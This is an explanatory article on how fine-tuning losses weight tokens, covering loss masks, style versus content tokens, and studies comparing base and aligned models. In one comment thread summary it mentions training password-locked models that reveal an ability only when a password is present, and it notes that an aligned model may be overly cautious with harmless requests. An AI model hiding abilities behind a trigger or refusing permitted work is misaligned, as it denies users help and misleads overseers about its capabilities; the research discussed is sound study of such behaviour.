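# Separating style tokens from content tokens in fine-tuning losses

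## How a fine-tuning loss treats each token

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further to adapt it to a new task or manner of answering. In the most common form, developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model until it gives those answers high probability. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the usual procedure weights every token of an answer equally. But tokens serve different purposes. In the answer "Sure, that would be Canberra", "Sure" sets a tone and "Canberra" answers the question. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to distinguish such tokens and weight them differently in training. Some want to improve reasoning, while others want to change one behavior, such as a tone of false certainty, without changing the rest of the model.

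### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses an example vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each prediction is about 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1. A rare name may be split into several tokens, and those after the first often have a probability close to 1.

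A base model has learned only to predict text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training models after pretraining, gives an example: asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with more questions about capitals. An aligned model is the same model after training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and it answers "Paris". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, is usually the first step in turning a base model into an aligned one. It uses the same loss function as pretraining. At each position, the model reads the prompt and the earlier tokens of the example answer, then predicts the next token. The loss at that position depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows.

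Call that probability $p_t$. The penalty is $-\log p_t$, also known as the token's surprisal: zero if the model was certain of the token, and larger without limit as $p_t$ approaches zero. The loss for an answer is a weighted average of these penalties:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t w_t \log p_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

$w_t$ is the token weight. Ordinary SFT sets it to 1 for every answer token. A loss mask is a set of weights in which each weight is 0 or 1, and a token with weight 0 is a masked token.

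To see what the loss does to the model, one has to go a step further back. Before it produces probabilities, the model produces a raw score $z_v$, called a logit, for each vocabulary item $v$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. For the target token $y$ the penalty is therefore $-z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The first term has derivative $-1$ with respect to the target's logit and 0 with respect to all others; the second has derivative $p_v$ with respect to each logit. Adding them, and putting the weights back in, gives

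$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t,v}} = \frac{w_t}{\sum_s w_s}\,\bigl(p_{t,v} - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]\bigr)$$

which is the predicted distribution minus a "one-hot" target, a distribution with 1 on the example's token and 0 everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient. It raises the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_t$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability that token had. If the example begins with "Sure" and the model would have preferred "Certainly", then "Certainly" loses more than any absurd alternative does. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, call the result surface-form overfitting: the loss penalizes valid paraphrases as if they were errors.

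Take the Canberra answer with invented probabilities, and leave the punctuation aside.

| Token | Probability | Loss | Share of the loss | $1 - p_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.02 | 3.91 | 83% | 0.98 |
| that, would, be | 0.9 each | 0.32 in total | 7% | 0.10 each |
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.51 | 11% | 0.40 |

The opener, meaning the first few tokens of a response, accounts for about 83% of the loss, although it contributes nothing to the answer. Its share of the gradient is smaller because the loss on a token has no upper limit, while the gradient on its logit cannot exceed 1. The last column sums to 1.68 over the five tokens, with "Sure" accounting for 58% and "Canberra" for 24%. An unlikely opener therefore dominates training, but by less than a loss curve suggests. If a mask removes the opener, the loss is averaged over four tokens instead of five, and "Canberra" accounts for 57% of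 the remaining gradient total.

These are gradients on logits, but training changes parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient on the parameters is at least some constant times $1 - p_t$, and conclude that less likely tokens inevitably produce larger gradients. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it only sets a minimum for each token, and a likely token's gradient can be well above its minimum. The proof also assumes that small parameter changes can move every logit independently. This fails when training leaves the output layer frozen, because that layer computes the logits from an internal vector with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The claim still seems right as a description of the usual tendency.

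*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar diagnosis by a different argument. The gradient of $-\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $-1/p$, so SFT resembles reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the example and an extra weight of $1/p$. That weight is 50 for "Sure" and under 2 for "Canberra". But the probability of an unlikely token also responds weakly to its logit, which offsets the large weight. The softmax derivative, which *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) works out step by step, is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying it by $1/p$ gives $1 - p$ again, or 0.98 for "Sure".

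Whether a large gradient on an unlikely token is a fault depends on why the token was unlikely. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that a low probability can mean that the example's token is doubtful, that it is one of many acceptable choices, or that the model lacks the knowledge SFT is supposed to teach. If the model had wrongly learned that Australia's capital was Sydney, it might also have given "Canberra" a probability of 0.02, and the developers would have wanted the large correction.

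### Masking the user's turn

The simplest loss mask selects tokens by speaker, not by style. A chat transcript contains both the user's and the assistant's messages, and developers generally want the model to learn only the assistant's. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) wrote this rule as a formula that gives weight 1 to tokens between the marker that opens an assistant turn and the next user marker, and weight 0 to the rest. For longer conversations, the RLHF Book describes training on either the final assistant turn alone or every assistant turn, with the user's turns masked in both cases.

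In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Sam Marks calls leaving out this mask by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research, and reports seeing it in almost every project he supervises. In his example, a user asks for a joke and the assistant refuses to engage in humor. The loss should cover only the refusal, so that the model learns to produce it given the request. Without the mask, the model also learns to write requests for jokes. Software defaults may partly explain why the error persists. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, an open-source training tool, the mask is on by default for data stored as prompt and completion, but developers must turn on a separate setting for data stored as whole conversations.

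The replies collected under *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* differ on how much harm comes from training on both sides of a conversation. One commenter says a friend did this in 2021 with a customer service model, which then made a sexual comment during a demonstration to a potential customer. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once typed the comment. The commenter is still not sure that training on both sides is a mistake in general, because models often benefit from related side tasks. Marks answers that he had research in mind and would be mildly surprised if the practice often caused strange effects in commercial use. Another commenter trains password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and finds it easier to instill this behavior without damaging other abilities when the mask is on. Long system prompts that recur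 across transcripts are a likely cause of the damage, since the model ends up memorizing them.

The same commenter suspects limited room in the LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights in which many projects store a fine-tuning update. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) writes the result as $W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank $r$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the adapter has about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that $B$ starts at zero by default, so training begins from the unchanged model.

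There is decent evidence that masking the whole prompt is not optimal for performance. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that training on the instructions as well helps when instructions are long and answers short, or when there are few training examples. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a controlled comparison on math problems, with an average score of 39.4 without the mask and 38.7 with it. In the largest test, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with prompt and response weights between 0 and 1 for *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. The standard setting (prompt 0, response 1) never had the highest average score over five benchmarks in the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average.

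That number is biased upward, because the best of 35 settings was picked on the same benchmarks that measure the gain. And when Chatterjee and colleagues look at each benchmark separately, the best prompt weight is zero in 32 of 75 cases. In those cases the best setting differs from ordinary SFT at most by an overall scale on the loss, which the division by $\sum_t w_t$ above would cancel. Their results support trying a small prompt weight when the aim is a good general assistant. This doesn't carry over to experiments on what a model learns from certain answers, because there the prompt tokens are an uncontrolled second source of training. Such experiments also need the same mask in every condition, since otherwise either the type of answer or the mask could have caused a difference. *MathShikkha* (2026), which compares training on bare answers with training on worked reasoning in Bangla,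 keeps one mask throughout for this reason.

### What a mask leaves in place

A masked token stays in the model's input, and every later prediction depends on it. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) masks all of a wrong answer except a closing tag that labels it as unverified, so the model learns to reject such answers without being directly trained to write them.

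The same holds for the opener in the Canberra example. With "Sure" masked, the loss no longer trains the model to begin that way, but it still trains the model to say "Canberra" after "Sure, that would be". If the fine-tuned model then opens differently, it answers in a slightly different context from the one it was trained on.

A weight of 0 also does not freeze the model's behavior at that position. The gradient on the logits there is zero, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li et al., 2025) shows for its own mask. But all positions share the same parameters, so updates from the unmasked tokens can raise or lower the probability of "Sure".

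### Style tokens and content tokens

A substitution test distinguishes style tokens from content tokens. A style token mainly sets tone, format, persona or transitions, and a writer could swap it for another, such as "Sure" for "Certainly", without changing what the text asserts. A content token is one whose replacement would change a fact, a reasoning step or an action, as replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" would.

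Ruan and colleagues run a mechanical version of the test on math problems that the model has already solved correctly. They replace a token with the model's second and third choices, let the model finish the solution each time, and check the final answer. If every replacement leads to a wrong answer, they count the token as critical. For example, "calculate" can be replaced with "determine", but replacing "consider" with "break" ruins the solution. Only a small share of tokens, often under 12%, is critical. This test differs slightly from the definition above because the rest of the text may change too. If a replacement introduces a false step but the model recovers, the token counts as replaceable. A word like "consider" can also count as critical even though it hardly carries a fact. The method also needs answers that a program can check. Liu and colleagues avoid that requirement by having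 another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare several answers to a question and label tokens as "core" or "trivial", but the labels then depend on that model's judgment.

Many words can't be labeled simply as style or content. "Not" can soften a suggestion ("why not start with the easy part?"), but in most sentences removing it reverses the claim. "However" marks a transition, but replacing it with "therefore" turns an objection into a conclusion. In "this medicine is completely safe", the word "completely" is a matter of register because it affects how certain the sentence sounds. It is also part of the claim, since a reader who hears "generally safe" will ask about the exceptions. A mask that removes the overconfident tone therefore also removes part of what the sentence asserts.

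The same word can also be style in one sentence and content in another. "Right" is style in "Right, let's begin" and content in "turn right at the bridge", so a fixed list of style words will misclassify some tokens of both kinds. Refusal phrases are harder to classify because the result depends on which replacements the test allows and whether the text that follows may change. "I cannot" at the start of a response asserts very little about the world, and "I'm unable to" could replace it with the rest of the text unchanged. But if "Sure" replaces it and the model continues from there, the model may help instead of refusing.

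One way to avoid labeling tokens by hand is to run two models over the same text and find where their predictions differ. Such comparisons suggest that aligned and base models differ mostly on style tokens. The usual measure is KL divergence, $\sum_v p_v \log (p_v / q_v)$, which measures how far a distribution $p$ is from a distribution $q$ at one position and is zero only when they are identical. Suppose an aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 where the base model gives it 0.02, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then about 1.68. The reverse divergence is 0.81, so a comparison has to state which model comes first.

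## Comparing a model before and after alignment, token by token

Researchers began comparing aligned models with their base models token by token to test a claim that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of its familiar formats to use with people. If this is right, alignment should change mostly style tokens, and a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

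### Early evidence from human ratings

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 example answers. Three quarters of the answers came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote most of the others in the even tone of an AI assistant. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. GPT-4 was the strongest model at the time, so 43% was a striking result for so little data, even with ties included.

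Many of the handwritten answers open by acknowledging the question, a detail that fits the hypothesis less well because preliminary tests suggested that this format improved the model. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the opener helps the model reason before it answers. If so, the opener can affect the content that follows even though it asserts nothing.

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, whose results make such ratings hard to interpret. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Fine-tuning did transfer ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used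 a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Factual accuracy did not improve. On Natural Questions, which tests facts about Wikipedia topics, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Raters without expertise or much time missed the errors. The drop probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because the test counts only exact matches and a correct but chatty answer may not match. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. But training on the broad ChatGPT data did not raise scores on any benchmark they measured, including tests of coding and general knowledge.

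These results support half of the hypothesis. A model can acquire the style of a stronger model without its knowledge, as one would expect if knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. But the results weaken the evidence in *LIMA*, which rests largely on the kind of rating that style can sway. There was also an exception to the pattern, in which the two models' scores rose to 22 and 27 when Gudibande and colleagues trained them on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers instead. The scores don't show whether these examples taught the models some facts or taught them to state facts they already knew in the form that the test accepts.

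### Ranking the aligned model's tokens with the base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer up to that point, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the aligned model's next token. The results for Llama-2 7B and its chat version were as follows.

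| Rank given by the base model | Name of the position | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unshifted | 77.7% |
| 2 or 3 | Marginal | 14.5% |
| 4 or lower | Shifted | 7.8% |

Lin and colleagues also compared two models aligned with SFT alone, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, with their base models, Llama-2 and Mistral. They reported that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted across the three pairs of models.

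The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They included greetings and thanks ("Hello", "Thank"), transitions ("However"), the beginnings of lists ("Here are some"), and parts of apologies and refusals ("sorry", "cannot"). "Remember" often shifted near the end of an answer, where it introduced a closing reminder. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In one example, the base model's top-ranked token matched the aligned model's for the answer, "Chihuahua", and for most of the details about the breed's size.

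The KL divergence between the two models also fell over the course of the answer, and the probability the base model gave to the aligned model's tokens rose steadily, ending close to 1. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of those tokens in the base model's predictions was better than 5. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge needed to answer comes from the base model.

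"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" also tests whether prompting alone can produce an aligned model's style. Its method, URIAL, leaves the base model unchanged and puts a system prompt and three example answers before each question. On the paper's own set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

### Agreement that comes from the prefix

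The ranking method measures how highly the base model ranks each token of an existing answer, given the text before it. In the Canberra example from the previous section, the base model is given "Sure, that would be" and only has to supply "Canberra". Given only the question, it might have continued with more questions about capitals. A high rank for "Canberra" is therefore good evidence that the base model stores the fact, but poor evidence that it would have answered the question on its own.

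A rough calculation shows how much the prefix matters. The base model's first choice differs from the aligned model's token at 22.3% of positions. If those positions were spread evenly, a base model that always picked its first choice would, on average, diverge from the aligned answer at the fourth or fifth token. In practice it would tend to diverge sooner, because the differences cluster at the start. From then on it would be writing a different text, and the 77.7% figure does not measure how often the two models would agree on that text.

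The decline along the answer is ambiguous in the same way. Later tokens may need less alignment, but the prefix also contains more and more of the aligned model's decisions about whether to answer, and in what order, length and tone. A base model that continues a half-finished list in the same style is following the preceding text, as it was pretrained to do. Lin and colleagues partly acknowledge this by saying that base models behave like aligned ones when given a suitable prefix.

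Any two competent models should agree on many tokens, because grammar fixes many of them, as does the spelling of names split across several tokens. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, made the same kind of comparison between a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and an ordinary assistant model with 1.5 billion. Although one is far more capable than the other, the two models chose the same token at roughly 70% of positions over most of a long answer. The texts differ from those of Lin and colleagues, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but this result makes Lin and colleagues' 77.7% look less impressive.

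Comparing ranks also misses some changes. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.30 and "What" 0.29, while the aligned model gives "Sure" 0.95. The position counts as unshifted because "Sure" ranks first in both models, even though alignment has more than tripled its probability and cut that of "What" to at most 0.05. A measure that compares the whole distributions, such as KL divergence, detects this change.

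### Swapping the tokens that differ

Even an accurate count of shifted tokens doesn't show how much they matter. Measuring that requires exchanging the tokens and seeing what happens to the answer. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) reports this test on models trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. In this kind of training, a model writes many attempts, a program checks the final answers, and the model is updated to make successful attempts more likely.

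To find the positions where the trained model differs from its base, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{m_v}$$

The order of the two models no longer matters, and the value can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It is 0.23 for the earlier example, in which the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.02. Meng and colleagues treat values above 0.1 as high in much of their analysis. By this measure, more than 98% of positions barely changed after training with SimpleRL, and more than 83% barely changed after training with DAPO, which allows larger updates.

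They then had the base model write each answer, but took the next token from the trained model whenever the divergence passed a threshold. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, the base model (Qwen2.5-32B) solved about 8%. Changing 3.9% of its tokens, or 38 per answer, raised accuracy above 25%, the level of the trained model (SimpleRL). In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote and the base model supplied 29 tokens per answer, and accuracy fell to about 8%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain did not come from any single token.

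For the DAPO model, changing 7.8% of tokens raised accuracy from 8% to more than 44%. Lin and colleagues happened to find the same percentage of shifted tokens for Llama-2. The two percentages measure different things, and reasoning training may well differ from alignment in this respect. Still, the comparison shows that changing only a small share of tokens doesn't necessarily have a small effect.

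Lin and colleagues' ranking scheme would also have counted most of these positions as unshifted or marginal, because the trained model's first choice was already among the base model's top three. This was true of over 80% of high-divergence positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

Meng and colleagues describe the exchanged tokens as mostly plausible and often interchangeable to a human reader, yet the base model's choices gradually made the trained model's reasoning go wrong. This complicates any division of tokens into style and content. Many of these tokens would count as style in a substitution test that keeps the rest of the text fixed, but some would count as critical in a test that lets the model continue, like the one Ruan and colleagues ran on math solutions.

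The experiment doesn't show that the base model could have solved the problems on its own. The combined system runs both models at every position and needs the trained model to determine where to intervene. The count of 38 tokens also excludes tokens from the trained model that matched the base model's choice. Including those, the trained model supplied 75 tokens per answer.

### Training only the output layer

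Another way to measure how shallow alignment is would be to limit which part of the base model may change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allowed changes only in the output layer, the final matrix $W$ that turns the model's internal vector $h_t$ into logits. They froze everything before it and added a trainable correction:

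$$\hat{l}_t = (W + \Delta W)\,h_t$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to reduce the KL divergence of the aligned model's predictions from those of the modified base model. In this way the new layer imitates the aligned model directly, without learning from a separate set of human-written answers that might contain new facts. Whatever the new layer can learn counts as superficial for Chen and colleagues, and whatever it can't learn counts as deep. Their results for Llama-2 7B were:

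| Test | Base model | Base model with new output layer | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful requests (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Grade-school math, correct answers | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 |

The new layer reproduces all of the measured gain in safety, nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA and about half of the gain in math. With the 13B model, the TruthfulQA score rises from 0.23 to 0.55, well short of the aligned model's 0.71, but the layer recovers slightly more of the math gain than it does with the smaller model.

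The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence of knowledge than the name suggests. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and misconceptions. A base model may store the correct answer and still give the popular one, since pretraining rewards it for predicting what people write. A more careful style could therefore raise the score without adding any facts. That would explain why a new output layer does much better on TruthfulQA than in math.

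Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on methods that take less compute. With URIAL, Llama-2 7B scored 0.049 in math and 0.41 on TruthfulQA, far below the new output layer. The *LIMA* recipe did about as poorly, scoring 0.058 and 0.42, and raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.66 to 0.84. A model that has learned to follow instructions from a small set of examples also follows more harmful instructions. The base model's abilities may need only a little training to surface, but a thousand well-formatted examples did not supply everything that alignment had added to Llama-2.

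One math problem shows where the output layer helps and where it fails. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at \$68 per dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model adds the three prices, ignores the quantities and answers \$203. With the new output layer, it opens with "To find the total cost" and gets all three subtotals right: \$204, \$160 and \$330. It then adds them up to \$894. The aligned model gives the correct total, \$694.

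The same error also occurs in the token comparison. Even when the base model reads the aligned model's correct work up to the total, its first choice for the next digit is still 8, where the aligned model writes 6. The shifted token here is a content token, and it alone determines whether the answer is right.

### Is a change to the output layer superficial?

The definition is defensible because only the frozen layers combine information from different parts of the text, so the new matrix can only read the existing vector differently, not add a step of computation. If changing the matrix is enough to reproduce a behavior, the base model must already have had most of what the behavior requires.

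However, each token a model generates becomes part of its input. Once the new layer has selected "To find" instead of a heading, the frozen layers process different text, which can change everything they compute afterwards. This is presumably how a single layer that can't reason raised the math score almost fourfold.

The safety result needs a similar qualification. To refuse harmful requests and still solve math problems, the new layer must receive a vector that already contains some sign of harmfulness, which evidently came from pretraining. "Superficial" then means that alignment did not have to teach the model to recognize harm, not that refusing is a matter of tone. A model that refused everything would also have scored 0.00 on harmful requests. The other scores show that this model doesn't refuse everything, but it may still be too cautious with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

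The definition can also count style as content. A closing reminder that fits the particular advice in a long answer is arguably style, but the output layer may be unable to predict its wording from one frozen vector. Chen and colleagues find that their new layer removes nearly all of the divergence in roughly the first ten tokens, where safety training makes much of its change, but much less of it in later tokens. They interpret the remaining divergence as deeper knowledge, though some of it could be style that depends on context.

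The change is also large. Llama-2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, so $\Delta W$ contains about 131 million numbers, 2,000 times as many as a LoRA adapter of rank 8 on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Yet the adapter would count as deep because it sits inside the network. It seems best to treat the experiment as a lower bound on how much of the aligned model's behavior the frozen layers can already support.

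### How much information alignment adds

Part of the disagreement is over what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, find three arguments for the hypothesis: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt or some other change at inference is enough. URIAL fits the third argument, where they place work by Hewitt and colleagues (2024) on following instructions without instruction tuning. Such results show that a base model can be made to follow instructions, but they don't show that alignment adds nothing more, as URIAL's math scores illustrate.

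The main objection they discuss comes from Raghavendra and colleagues (2024). If the base model already had the knowledge and ability, performance should level off after very little fine-tuning. On many tasks it levels off only after a lot of fine-tuning, so these critics consider the hypothesis incomplete.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle the matter by measuring information. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the help of the model:

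$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, which puts all three arguments on one scale. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit, so they built many programs and recorded the length and performance of each. Their tasks covered math, translation and instruction following, and their models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. On some of the tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model to strong performance. By comparison, the output layer of Chen and colleagues takes 262 megabytes before compression, at two bytes per number.

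The measurements show that pretraining makes strong performance possible, in line with the hypothesis. But for models with only pretraining, programs typically had to reach megabytes to gigabytes in size before performance stopped improving, which fits the objection. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, far shorter programs reached the same level. Post-training therefore contributes a lot, even if it mostly makes existing abilities easy to reach. We can't tell from program length which tokens post-training affects.

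### Shifts in reasoning models

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from 2023 assistants that answered directly. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning first, and they show a different pattern along the answer. Li and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solve problems and checked at each position whether a smaller model would have chosen the same token. Disagreement between an ordinary assistant model and its base faded along the answer, as Lin and colleagues had found. Disagreement between the reasoning model and either of these dropped to about 20% of positions, then rose to about 30% and stayed there.

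The disagreement was near 40% at the first token of a sentence and soon fell to about 15%. Frequent words at the start of sentences were "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". Training on reasoning text seems to matter more than size here. The reasoning model was about twenty times as large as the others, but a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on similar data, rarely disagreed with it.

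Li and colleagues call these words stylistic, which is in tension with their conclusion that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. "Wait" has no factual content and could be replaced by "hold on", but it often begins a check of the previous step, and without it the model might carry an error forward. In another experiment, the large model began each sentence and a weaker model took over once the two had agreed for several tokens in a row. This kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance with 30% to 50% less computation. The result suggests that much of the large model's advantage lies in how it begins sentences, although it also continued writing wherever the two models still disagreed.

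How much a model shifts also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math questions twice, once with SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model and once with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On math problems, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 after SFT on short solutions and 0.084 after reinforcement learning. On an instruction-following test unrelated to math, the values were 0.283 and 0.019. The average token moved 10.6 ranks after SFT and 0.98 after reinforcement learning.

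In one example, a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 390 tokens changed rank after SFT and 15 after reinforcement learning. When the prompt asked for a resignation email, the counts were 158 and 14, and the SFT model's shifted tokens included many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm". These counts come from answers of different lengths, so they exaggerate the contrast if the SFT model wrote more, a problem the averages don't have. SFT also hurt general abilities. On tasks such as conversation and instruction following, the mean score was 45.7 for the base model, at most 29.0 after SFT and 53.2 after reinforcement learning.

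Meng and colleagues also found that SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning, and moved more tokens up from outside the base model's top three. Their SFT data was 42,000 answers distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In both studies, SFT trained a model to copy another model's text, while reinforcement learning used text the model had written itself. Given the gradient in the previous section, this difference in data should be enough to produce different results, since another model's phrasing contains many tokens to which the learner assigns low probability. A fairer test of SFT would train the model on its own correct answers.

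The training text also matters a good deal. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that they had rewritten as everyday stories with step-by-step solutions. SFT on this data raised the average over six general reasoning tests from 58.9 to 61.6. SFT on the original programming problems lowered it to 45.1, while reinforcement learning on those problems lowered it only to 56.5. SFT doesn't always damage other abilities, but it appears to be more sensitive than reinforcement learning to what the examples look like.

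These comparisons show where a model has changed, but they don't yet show how to weight tokens in training. A fixed list of words to weight won't work. Meng and colleagues found "the" among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although most occurrences of "the" hardly shifted. They also tried weighting tokens in reinforcement learning by how far each token's prediction had moved in the latest update. The average math score rose from 42.5 to 45.1 when they gave more weight to tokens that had moved a lot, and to 44.9 when they gave more weight to tokens that had moved little.

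## Sorting training tokens by comparing two models

Comparing two models can also help researchers decide how much weight to give each training token. Before fine-tuning, they run both models over the example answers and subtract one model's loss from the other's at every token. One is usually the model they plan to fine-tune. The other has had extra training, and the meaning of the difference depends on what that training contained.

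### Selection by a reference model

This kind of token selection started in pretraining. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of math web pages and tracked its loss on individual tokens. The loss fell clearly for 26% of tokens, stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%. Most of the training therefore went into tokens from which the model learned little.

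To find the useful ones, they trained a second model, the reference model, on half a billion tokens of high-quality math text. They then scored every token of the web pages by its excess loss:

$$L_\Delta(x_i) = L_\theta(x_i) - L_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i)$$

$L_\theta$ is the loss of the model in training, and $L_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the loss of the reference model. A high score means that the reference model predicts the token much better, so the model in training can probably still learn from it. A token that both models predict well scores near zero, and so does a typing error that neither can predict. Training on only the highest-scoring 60% of tokens raised the average over nine math and science benchmarks from 21.6 to 38.1. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the top 70% raised the average from 55.8 to 66.2.

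Much of the gain seems to come from the reference data. When the reference model learned from the same web pages instead, selection raised a similar average by at most 3.3 points. That experiment also scored tokens differently, using the reference model's loss and uncertainty, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Exchanging answers between questions

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained their second model on deliberately mismatched answers. They wanted to improve agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Example answers for agents often follow a fixed pattern, with a "Thought" explaining which function to call, an "Action" naming it, and an "Action Input" listing its arguments. They also contain many stock phrases, such as "Based on the user's request" and "By doing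 so". Ye and colleagues call the labels and stock phrases "boilerplate" and everything specific to the task "reasoning".

The shuffle-aware discriminator method takes 1% of the data, randomly reassigns the answers among the questions, and trains a copy of the model on the resulting pairs. In one pair, a trader asks for several indicators of Bitcoin's price, and the answer looks up the highest and lowest values of Apple's stock. The copy can still learn that answers begin with "Thought" and that "I need to call" often comes next, but nothing in the trader's question helps it predict "AAPL".

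Finally, both the original model and the tuned copy read the training answers, now paired with the right questions. For each token $y_k$ the method computes the difference

$$LD(y_k) = \ell_s(y_k) - \ell_o(y_k) = \log \frac{p_o(y_k)}{p_s(y_k)}$$

where $s$ stands for the copy tuned on shuffled data and $o$ for the original. If the loss fell or stayed the same, the token was predictable without the right question, and the method labels it boilerplate. If the loss rose, the label is reasoning. With invented numbers, suppose tuning raises the probability of "Action" from 0.6 to 0.99 and lowers that of a product name from 0.5 to 0.05. The differences are −0.50 and 2.30.

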